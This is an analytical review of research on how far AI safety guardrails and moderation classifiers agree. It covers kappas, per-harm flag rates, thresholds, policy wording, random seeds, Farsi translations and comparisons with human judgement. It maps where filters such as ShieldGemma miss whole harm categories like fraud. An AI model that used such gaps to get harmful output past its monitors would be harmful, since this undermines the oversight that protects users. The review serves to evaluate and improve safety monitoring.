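Indira Saravanan and Fraser studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. They wanted to find out whether this makes models less safe. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, they generated harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help to answer, and selected 346 of them covering 20 kinds of harm. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under four conditions:

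- without any documents
- with an article that contained the answer
- with articles on the same topic that did not contain it
- with random harmless articles

This produced 6,920 answers. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma labelled each one. ShieldGemma's label was "unsafe" if its score exceeded 0.5 on any of four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material.

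Kappa between Llama Guard and WildGuard was 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. The paper also reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, but that includes a fourth set of labels, in which Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer was accurate. For the three guardrails alone, the figure is probably about 0.54, based on the average of the pairs. WildGuard agreed with the accuracy labels (0.67) about as well as it agreed with Llama Guard, which makes some sense because an accurate answer in this benchmark usually gives the user the dangerous information.

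Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of the answers, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. The following figures are rough estimates based on these rates and the kappas. Llama Guard and WildGuard gave the same verdict on about 90% of the answers. WildGuard flagged about 86% of the answers Llama Guard flagged, and Llama Guard flagged about 62% of those WildGuard flagged. ShieldGemma agreed with each of the others on 84% to 86% of the answers, but it flagged only about 61% of the answers Llama Guard flagged and 53% of those WildGuard flagged.

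The benchmark counts an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guardrails flag it, which happened in 17.4% of cases. Together with the overlaps, that figure implies that all three guardrails flagged about 7% of the answers and at least one flagged about 26%.

Easy cases raise these numbers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser initially counted 4,065 of the answers as refusals, which a guardrail has little reason to flag. If neither Llama Guard nor WildGuard flagged any of these refusals, kappa between the two would be about 0.53 on the remaining 2,855 answers, compared with 0.66 for all the answers.

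### Similar flag rates, different harms

The overall flag rates are within six percentage points of one another. Broken down by type of harm, they differ much more.

| Kind of harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
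| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| Abuse | 8.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| All 20 kinds | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged 1 of the models' 400 answers to questions about fraud and scams, while Llama Guard flagged 59 and WildGuard 65. ShieldGemma still flagged a higher share of answers overall than Llama Guard because it flagged many more about weapons and violence. Anyone who compared only the overall rates before replacing one with the other would miss these differences.

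By majority vote of the guardrails, all five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had the article containing the answer, and least often when they had random articles. The trends were broadly the same under each guardrail, although the percentages differed. So guardrails can agree on which condition is more dangerous while disagreeing about a large share of the individual answers they flag.

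### Studies that report only percentages

Other studies compare guardrails without calculating kappa, often to check some other result. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to judge whether models had complied with harmful requests. On 467 responses, WildGuard agreed with it 91.2% of the time and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 agreed 90.5% of the time. Agreement was 84.8% for the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognise whether a response carries out the harmful request in the HarmBench jailbreak test. The study's own safety method let through between 1.96% and 2.82% of harmful requests, depending on which of the four judges was used, so its main conclusion held.

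Without the flag rates, these percentages can't be compared with the kappas above. Agreement of 91.2% would mean a kappa of 0.82 if WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each flagged half of the 467 responses, but only 0.08 if each flagged 5%. In *AdversaBench* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of 45 cases, yet every kappa was slightly negative because the judges marked nearly every case as a failure. Those judges were general language models looking for failures in reasoning, tool use and instruction following, not guardrails.

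Flag rates alone sometimes rule out close agreement. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2%, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. Kappa therefore can't exceed about 0.10 between Llama Guard and OpenAI's endpoint, or about 0.05 between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. Kim and colleagues ran each filter five times on every transcript and took the majority verdict, and only a few cases varied, usually by a secondary category.

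About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under one category, "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. This is probably because counsellors often give suggestions. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3% of the transcripts, close to the rates for the other two filters.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, allows a similar calculation for harmful text. It used 100 question-and-answer pairs that its creators had classed as harmful in each of eleven categories. On average across categories, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 95% and Llama Guard 4 caught 70%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the harmful pairs. The widest gap between filters was in a category where Qwen3Guard caught 93% and OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 38%. In another category, the same two caught 98% and 95%.

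### Classifiers with different jobs, and judges with the same instructions

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, by Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), reports the lowest kappas. They ran four classifiers that well-known safety benchmarks use for scoring on responses by five language models. They compared every pair of classifiers on each of four benchmarks and got 24 kappas, from 0.001 to 0.384, with 22 below 0.20. They see this as a sign of minimal consensus about what is harmful, and suspect that the two higher values reflect shared training data or similar architectures.

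A simpler explanation for much of this disagreement is that the classifiers measure different things. Perspective API and ToxiGenRoBERTa look for toxic or hateful language, the HarmBench classifier looks for compliance with a harmful request, and a Longformer model from the Do-Not-Answer benchmark measures whether a model refuses to answer. Polite instructions for making a bomb are not toxic in Perspective's sense, and an insult in reply to a harmless question does not comply with any dangerous request. The two highest kappas are both between classifiers with similar purposes: 0.384 for the HarmBench classifier and the Longformer model on HarmBench, and 0.331 for Perspective and ToxiGenRoBERTa on RealToxicityPrompts. These results are a good reason not to treat "harmfulness" scores from different benchmarks as equivalent, but they are weak evidence of how often two guardrails that a developer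 might choose between would agree. Perspective is also being phased out, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which discusses what should replace it.

Even classifiers built for the same task can disagree. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two classifiers that judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, one from HarmBench and a smaller one from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The success rates they measured differed substantially, and the size of the difference depended on the model and the attack.

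LLM judges given the same instructions often agree more closely. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the same rubric to rate the harmfulness of answers to 300 requests, with a kappa of 0.88. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 judged HarmBench responses, with a kappa of 0.705 for a two-way verdict and 0.637 with a third option for borderline cases. Agreement depended on which model had written the responses. Across two-way and three-way verdicts, kappa ranged from 0.578 for a Qwen model to 0.806 for a Llama model.

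*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three judges to score harmful compliance in 160 test runs, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the runs almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, while MiniMax M2.5 was the outlier, with correlations of only 0.65 and 0.60 with them. These judges are general models with a shared rubric, and they agreed more than guardrails with separate policies do. However, the texts they scored also differed from those the guardrails classified, so the higher agreement can't all be attributed to the rubric.

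### The measurements side by side

| Systems | Texts | Sample | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge v0.1 and Qwen3Guard 8B | Web sentences, submitted as prompts | 308,308 stated | Kappa 0.604 | Stranisci and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge v0.1 | Same | Same | Kappa 0.340 | Stranisci and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard 8B | Same | Same | Kappa 0.301 | Stranisci and colleagues |
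| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | Answers to harmful questions | 6,920 | Kappa 0.66 | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
| ShieldGemma 2B with each of those two | Same | 6,920 | Kappa 0.47 and 0.48 | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
| Qwen3Guard 4B and WildGuard | Responses to harmful requests | 467 | 91.2% raw | *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* |
| Qwen3Guard 4B and Granite Guardian 4.1 | Same | 467 | 90.5% raw | Same |
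| Qwen3Guard 4B and HarmBench classifier | Same | 467 | 84.8% raw | Same |
| Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI moderation | Counselling transcripts | 258 | Kappa at most 0.10 (calculated) | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | Same | 258 | Kappa at most 0.05 (calculated) | Kim and colleagues |
| Four benchmark classifiers, all pairs | Responses on four benchmarks | Five models | Kappa 0.001 to 0.384 | Gugg and colleagues |
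| Two LLM judges, shared rubric | Answers rated for harmfulness | 300 | Kappa 0.88 | *It's Just a Small Weapon* |
| Two LLM judges, shared rubric | HarmBench responses | Three models | Kappa 0.705 | *Beyond Creed* |
| Three LLM judges | Test runs scored for harmful compliance | 160 | Alpha 0.63 | *Audit tools of the trade* |

Measured kappas of 0.30 to 0.66 suggest that two dedicated guardrails usually agree on most texts, largely because both pass the harmless ones. But one still passes a considerable share of the texts the other flags. Agreement can also fall below 0.30. In the counselling transcripts, it almost vanished when one filter had a category that matched the ordinary content of the conversation and the others did not.

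The table doesn't show which guardrails agree best in general. Llama Guard's kappa is about twice as high with WildGuard as with MD-Judge or Qwen3Guard, but the WildGuard comparison used model answers and the other two used web sentences. Llama Guard may have more in common with WildGuard, or model answers may be easier to agree on. Running all five guardrails from the two studies on both sets of texts would settle this and would not be expensive.

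Both studies also used texts much more likely to be harmful than ordinary traffic. The same filters would probably have higher raw agreement but lower kappa on ordinary traffic.

The measured guardrails are also getting old. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, dates Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard to 2024. The table has no kappas for Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer choosing between current filters would have to measure their agreement.

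## Why do filters reach different verdicts on the same text?

On the counselling transcripts, most of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and the other filters came from one category, specialised advice. Other disagreements are harder to trace. Filters with similar lists of harms can score a text differently, apply different thresholds to their scores or react to different words. Chance in training, the detail of the policy and its language also affect the verdict.

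### Different lists of harms

Researchers often test guardrails on harms they have listed themselves, but Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the rules for *POLY-GUARD* from outside documents. They collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including social media, finance, law, cybersecurity and government regulation, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that each broke a particular rule. The researchers also generated harmless counterparts on the same topics.

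They ran 19 filters on the resulting dataset of more than 100,000 texts. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the filters in four areas. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Guardrail | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity | Social media messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 4.8 |
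| Azure Content Safety | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 83.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.0 | 49.6 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| WildGuard | 56.6 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 67.9 | 90.4 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Llama Guard 4 did well on cybersecurity but caught only 3.8% of the unsafe texts based on the EU AI Act. Granite Guardian caught 79.3% of them, so the two filters must have disagreed on at least three quarters of these texts. Scope is a plausible reason, because the Act regulates how organisations use AI. For example, it bans some forms of social scoring, which has no obvious place among Llama Guard's categories. Scope could also explain ShieldGemma's zeros. None of its six harm types covers financial crime, and it had also passed almost every answer about fraud in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark.

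However, the published list of harms can explain only part of the difference. Llama Guard 2 caught 53.4% of the violations in the AI Act texts, Llama Guard 3 caught 38.7% and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.8%, although Meta did not shorten its list between versions. Detection also seems to depend on a filter's training examples.

Some low scores are probably unrelated to scope. The first version of MD-Judge caught less than 13% of the unsafe texts in every domain, including social media abuse, which its taxonomy covers. Its successor caught between 45% and 90%. MD-Judge was designed to score models' responses, whereas many texts in this dataset are stand-alone statements or requests, so the input format may explain its low scores. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails in general performed more reliably on conversations than on single requests.

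Granite Guardian's F1 of 67.9, the best result on the AI Act, is barely better than that of a program that flags everything. Such a program would score 66.7 on a set with equally many safe and unsafe texts, which is what the researchers aimed for. Part of the gap between Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 4 may therefore come from how readily each filter flags texts in this domain, rather than from how well it separates violations from compliant texts.

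### Seven systems on the same hateful sentences

Nearly every filter covers hate speech, so it is a better place to look for causes of disagreement other than scope. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on sentences built from a template. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Most also end with one of 70 additions, from vague calls to act to explicit calls for violence. The groups include religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations, but also Boomers, animal rights activists and Nazis. Some of the names are slurs.

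The template produced 958,500 hateful sentences. Fasching and Lelkes added 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral ones, and give the total as 1,336,750. (The three parts add up to 500 more than that, which is too small a difference to matter.)

Three of the systems are moderation services: OpenAI's endpoint, Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API. The other four are LLM judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each judge was prompted to write "T" if the text needed flagging or "F" if it was safe, and then a rating from 1 to 10. The study reports all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

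Mean scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, with the other three systems between them. Mistral's endpoint scored the sentences consistently high. The middle half of its scores fell within a range of 0.014, while the middle half of the scores from OpenAI's endpoint spanned 0.747, most of the scale.

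How much the seven systems' scores differed depended on the group targeted. They differed least on hateful sentences with the worst slurs. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores was above 0.2. The order of the systems can also change from one group to another.

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
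| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint has the lowest score in one column and the second highest in the other, as we would expect from a filter whose hate policy covers religion but not political attitudes. Filters may define protected groups differently, so scope can affect their verdicts even within a category that every filter has.

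### Where the threshold lies

The two moderation endpoints return a verdict with each score, so Fasching and Lelkes could work out the threshold at which each endpoint starts flagging text. Mistral's endpoint flagged every text above 0.629 and none below. OpenAI's threshold appeared to be 0.40.

Mistral's endpoint has the higher threshold but is not the more lenient of the two, because its scores are so high. The hateful sentences had a mean score of 0.943, and since no score can exceed 1, about 85% or more of them must have scored above 0.629. The higher threshold partly offsets the higher scores, so comparing only the thresholds or only the scores gives a misleading picture of which filter is stricter.

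The researchers estimated the four LLM judges' thresholds for each group by fitting a curve to the ratings and verdicts. These thresholds varied a lot. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for sentences with anti-Black slurs. Claude's and GPT-4o's were close to zero for some slurs, so they flagged almost every sentence containing those slurs, whatever rating they gave it.

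Fasching and Lelkes treat these differences as evidence that the judges apply different standards to different groups. That may be true, but "threshold" is a loose term because the prompt asked for the verdict before the rating, so the judge had not yet written a score to compare with a cut-off. The fitted curve only describes how verdicts and ratings tend to vary together. Mistral Large also often refused to rate sentences containing slurs, so its figures for those groups are based on incomplete data.

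### Friendly sentences with slurs in them

The positive sentences show more about which features of a text drive the score. They all follow the pattern "All [group] are great people", but some use a slur for the group. A filter should score a sentence with a slur high if it responds mainly to the slur, and low if it responds mainly to the friendly tone.

For sentences with anti-Black slurs, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. The verdicts almost certainly differed too. Scores can't be negative, so even if 0.142 is an average, at most 36% of the sentences averaged can have reached OpenAI's apparent threshold of 0.40. Claude's ratings are near the top of a scale on which the prompt described 10 as "extreme hate speech".

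The filters also disagreed on sentences without slurs. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 and 0.03. Sentences praising "alt-right members" scored 0.957 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.000 with GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's and Google's services appear to rely on the identity of the group, while OpenAI's relies more on the wording and tone of the sentence as a whole.

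They count high scores for praise of the Klan as false positives. This is questionable, because many platforms prohibit praise of hate groups, and a filter enforcing such a rule *should* flag "All KKK members are great people". Likewise, one policy may ban a slur wherever it occurs and another may ban only attacks on people. The experiment shows that the systems respond to different cues, but not whether crude associations or deliberate policies are the reason.

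### What the hate-speech scores leave open

The study's central comparison is between scores that measure different things. The endpoints' scores measure confidence that a text belongs to a prohibited category, the judges' ratings measure how severe the hate speech is, and Perspective's score measures toxicity. The published spreads of the judges' scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the researchers subtracted 1 from each rating and divided by 9. If so, GPT-4o's mean of 0.569 corresponds to a rating of about 6 out of 10, or a little more than "moderate hate speech". Mistral's endpoint could give 94% confidence that the same sentence is hateful without contradicting that rating.

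Comparing verdicts would have avoided this problem. Fasching and Lelkes collected verdicts from every system except Perspective, but they don't report what share of sentences each system flagged or a kappa for any pair of systems. Readers therefore can't tell from the study how often the systems disagreed about whether to flag the same sentence.

The sentences also have no human labels. The template counts a sentence as hateful based on its parts, so "Some Boomers are too sensitive" counts because "too sensitive" is among the hostile phrases. A low score for that sentence is hardly a failure. Mild sentences like this, which a reasonable person might not call hate speech, may account for part of the difference in average scores between groups and between systems.

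The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Each hostile phrase recurs in 17,750 sentences, and none has any context, irony or coded language. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that real hate speech is different. The systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. The study is therefore evidence of how moderation systems can differ, through their scale, threshold and the cues they respond to, but not of how much today's products disagree.

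### Chance in training

Two filters can disagree even if the same developer trains them on the same data with the same definition of harm. When a developer fine-tunes a classifier, the program fills the new final layer with random numbers and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed controls both steps, and each seed leads to a slightly different boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. The resulting models agree on texts far from the boundary but may disagree on texts close to it. Even models that make the same number of mistakes overall can make some of them on different texts.

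Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues measured it in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) by fine-tuning a small toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 models whose error rate was close to or below that of a published reference model and ran each on four datasets of toxic and non-toxic text.

On 34.2% of the texts, at least one of the 35 models gave a different verdict from the others. Because a single dissenter is enough for a text to count, disagreement between two guardrails should be compared with the figure for the average pair of models, which disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. On a typical disputed text, about 14% of the models disagreed with the other 86%. With a second classifier, trained on different data, there was some conflict among 16 models on 23.9% of the texts, and the average pair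 disagreed on 6.9%.

Gomez and colleagues compare these models to judges who flip a coin in a third of their cases. The analogy exaggerates, since most disputed texts have a clear majority verdict. A trained classifier of this kind also gives the same text the same verdict every time, and chance enters through which model the company happens to deploy. But the objection behind the analogy is reasonable. If a user's post disappears because of the random seed, no rule explains why, and nobody can tell from the deployed model alone that the seed was the cause.

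The ambiguity of some texts accounts for part of the disagreement between models, but not all of it. In two further datasets with labels from several annotators, the models conflicted more often on texts that had divided the annotators, but they also conflicted on texts that all annotators had labelled the same way.

Random seeds seem to account for only a minority of the disagreement between real guardrails, with differences in data, policy and design accounting for the rest. If two models each flag between a fifth and a half of all texts, 8.3% disagreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74 to 0.83, well above the values measured between guardrails. This comparison is rough because the classifiers were much smaller than current guardrails and Gomez and colleagues deliberately chose difficult datasets. On three of the four datasets, the reference model was right only 58% to 68% of the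 time, so many texts were probably close to the decision boundary. Fine-tuning a current guardrail several times with different seeds would give a better estimate.

### How much detail the policy gives

Researchers can change the policy in a general model's prompt without changing the model. Majumdar and colleagues tested 12 models this way on their 4,000 Bluesky posts, using four versions of the prompt. The first contained only Bluesky's labels and a one-sentence definition of each, 242 words in all. The second added the platform's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation in 1,574 words. The third instead added 1,198 words of detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes. The fourth included all of this material.

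When the models had only the short definitions, they flagged far more of the random posts than people did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flag rates and raised agreement between most pairs of models. The guidelines alone had little effect and sometimes lowered agreement slightly. This makes sense if the disagreement is mostly about borderline posts. A rule that exempts crude language about objects settles whether swearing at a broken printer is "rude", which a principle such as "respect others" leaves open.

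The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because the study measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which tends to rise as flags become rarer. On the random posts, fewer flags could have raised the coefficient even if the models were no better at flagging the same posts. Detailed rules also generally improved agreement on unlabelled posts that resemble moderated ones, and this result is more convincing because people judged over a third of those posts unsafe. The coefficient also compares exact labels rather than safe/unsafe verdicts, so two models that labelled a post "sexual" and "porn" counted as disagreeing although both flagged it.

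Bluesky does not publish the instructions its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write the rules based on documentation from Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The rules are long and specific for nudity, sexual content and gore, but for rudeness, threats and intolerance they consist of a few notes on exceptions.

In an earlier experiment, however, the wording of the prompt seemed to make little difference. Fasching and Lelkes had each of four LLM judges rate 1,000 potentially harmful sentences using ten prompts that varied in length, definition of hate speech and explanation of the rating scale. Each judge gave nearly the same ratings whichever prompt it received (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), but the judges still disagreed substantially with one another.

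The two findings are compatible. The Bluesky study also found that Gemma 4 gave the same safe/unsafe verdict under all four policies on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. More detail in the policy changes a model's verdict on only a few texts. But when most posts are harmless, those few can make up a large share of the posts that the models flag, and of those they disagree about. Template sentences such as "All [group] are animals" have less ambiguity for a detailed rule to resolve.

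Developers can also convey a policy through examples of past decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the full written policy with typical examples for each label, Gemma 4 assigned a different label to 17.6% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. The choice of examples mattered even more for some models. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of the random posts when given typical examples and 55.1% when given the past cases most similar to each post. Two companies could therefore run the same model with the same list of harms and get quite different verdicts.

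### The same policy in English and Farsi

Translating a policy or a text should not change a filter's verdict, since the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai article, tested this with questions that asylum seekers or the officers who interview them might ask a chatbot. The test used scenarios and policies developed by Roya Pakzad, and software by Daniel Nissani that runs several guardrails through one interface. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi, 180 answers in total.

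Three guardrails checked every answer twice, once against a policy written in English and once against its Farsi translation. FlowJudge and Glider scored answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a discrepancy when a guardrail's two scores for the same answer differed by at least two points. The third, a general model called GPT-5-nano, returned only whether the answer complied.

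| Guardrail | What counts as a discrepancy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | Two points or more | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Glider | Two points or more | 22 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | Opposite verdict | 6 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Glider's score changed considerably on 43% of the answers when only the language of the policy changed. Its explanations suggest that it had trouble with the Farsi text. In one case it criticised an answer for misrepresenting several names and terms, none of which appeared in that answer. Two guardrails that agree in English could easily disagree in another language if one handles that language much worse.

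FlowJudge's average scores were between 4.2 and 5.0 out of 5 in every condition. A filter that scores nearly everything highly has few opportunities to be inconsistent, so FlowJudge's stability doesn't necessarily mean that it handles Farsi better. Mozilla.ai's article makes this point too.

The test did not measure how often a guardrail's verdicts differ between two runs with the same policy, so some of the changes may be random variation. Averaging three runs of GPT-5-nano gives a steadier estimate of its discrepancy rate but does not remove the effect of this variation. Glider and FlowJudge had only one run each. The policy was also unusual for a guardrail because it required practical, accurate and respectful advice as well as harmless content. The figures may not apply to a simpler decision, such as whether a text explains how to build a weapon.

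### What a common policy would remove

If filters disagreed only because they had different rules, giving them the same rules would end the disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues came close to testing this with Llama Guard 4. They ran it on the Bluesky posts with its own harm taxonomy and then with Bluesky's policy. They also gave Bluesky's policy to Llama 4 Scout, the general model that Llama Guard 4 is based on. The table shows the share of posts flagged in each case.

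| Set of posts | Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 15.3% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Random | 11.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Similar to moderated posts | 26.8% | 27.3% | 49.3% |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 47.6% | 54.9% | 91.7% |

Under the common policy, the difference between the two filters' flag rates on the organisations' posts fell from about 13 percentage points to 2.5. This difference is the minimum share of posts on which the filters can disagree. It shrank because Llama Guard had raised some flags based on its own list and dropped them once it was given Bluesky's.

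On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, however, the two models still disagreed at least 37% of the time, compared with at least 44% before, despite having the same policy and a shared ancestor. Llama Guard often passed insults and nudity, although the policy it was given names both. Fine-tuning on one taxonomy apparently affected its verdicts in ways that a new policy in the prompt could not override.

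Mistral's Shieldstral, a small guardrail designed to accept any policy, had the opposite problem. Under Bluesky's rules it flagged 34.2% of the random posts, while a general Mistral model flagged 9.7%. The way the models were questioned may partly explain the difference. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, one for each harm label, and counted the post as unsafe if any of the ten scores reached 0.5. The general model chose a single label from the whole list. Using the same policy doesn't standardise these procedures or thresholds unless someone specifies them too.

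Mozilla.ai's test also gave its guardrails a common policy. Even with the English version of that policy, FlowJudge's average scores were 0.7 to 2.3 points higher than Glider's for the same groups of answers, after one point was added to Glider's scores to adjust for its 0-to-4 scale. A common policy also wouldn't remove disagreement caused by random seeds, because the models that Gomez and colleagues trained with different seeds already shared the same data and definition of toxicity.

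Other disagreements remain because the policy supports more than one verdict. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both received Bluesky's full policy and a post saying that "punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled the post a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the rule that allows provocative political commentary. Neither model was consistently stricter. When another post attacked a government institution with the words "Kill it with fire!", Qwen labelled it a threat and Gemma labelled it safe.

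This pattern was common. When the two models agreed on a label, they tended to cite the same rules, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 between their rule citation frequencies. When they disagreed, the correlation was 0.58. The models cited rules after giving their verdicts, so the citations may be justifications rather than causes. Still, they show that the policy could be used to support either verdict.

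An additional rule could settle any one of these cases, for instance by stating whether general approval of political violence counts as a threat. But someone would have to choose the rule, and people's values differ on such questions. Two of the study's authors independently reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed and chose the better decision for each. Their kappa was 0.27, and they made the same choice on only 40% of the posts that Gemma had labelled rude and Qwen had labelled safe.

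## How well do filters match human judgement?

No filter can match everyone's judgement when people disagree, but a filter might still match most people's judgement on most texts. Researchers who have tested this report anything from close agreement to almost none, largely because they asked people different questions about different texts.

Stranisci and colleagues report the largest mismatch between filters and human judgement. Two undergraduate linguistics students, a man and a woman interning with the research team, read 500 sentences from the audit and decided whether to remove each one. They agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences (kappa 0.46). They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrails had flagged and 88.5% of those that pretraining filters had flagged.

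The students' most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information (76 sentences) or expressed a political viewpoint (54). For example, one student objected to removing a sentence that accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners and win votes, because doing so would lose a political point of view. All three guardrails flagged that sentence. Some of the students' decisions are hard to reconcile. The guardrails flagged an advertisement for "camgirls" and another for call girls in Hyderabad. The students marked the first for removal because it objectified sex workers, but marked the second for keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

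### What the 91.3% measures

The 91.3% is a share of the flagged texts, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of the harmless ones. The two can differ widely when harmful text is rare. Among the 1,000 random Bluesky posts, people judged 27 unsafe, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 75 when it had Bluesky's policy. Even if it flagged all 27 unsafe posts, the other 48 flags, or 64%, would be on posts that people considered safe. The false-positive rate would be only about 5%, since those 48 were among 973 safe posts.

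The extra disagreement cases in the sample also pushed the figure up, because they probably include many flags that other systems did not support. Suppose a guardrail flags 1,000 sentences, of which other systems also flag 900. If people would remove 90% of those 900 but only 10% of the other 100, they agree with 82% of the guardrail's flags. In a sample with equal numbers from the two groups, they would agree with only 50%.

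The researchers also asked the students whether they would remove a document from a corpus, which is not the decision a guardrail is designed for. They presented this as a choice between the downsides of keeping the document and those of removing it, so a student could think a sentence harmful and still vote to keep it. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should respond to a message might weigh the downsides differently.

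Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent how judgements of harm vary between cultures and demographic groups. They call the annotation a first pass and claim only that people systematically disagree with the automated systems. This is a fair answer to the objection that two students are too few, but it doesn't address the other problems, which would remain even if a hundred annotators answered the same question about the same 500 sentences.

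The students' raw agreement and kappa together imply that each student voted to remove about 17% of the sentences on average, and that both voted to remove only 8% or 9%. If removal required both votes, the students would have kept about 91% of the whole sample, the same share as among the sentences that guardrails had flagged. The flags would then not have helped predict the students' decisions. This conclusion is tentative, because the paper doesn't explain how it counted split votes. The match would also be expected if guardrails had flagged nearly all 500 sentences.

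### Mentions of women and transgender people

The audit also compared flag rates for sentences that mention different groups of people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so they are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
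| MD-Judge v0.1 | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

All four systems flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues consider this over-flagging and call the result "epistemic erasure", because text about these groups is more likely to be removed from both training data and chatbot conversations.

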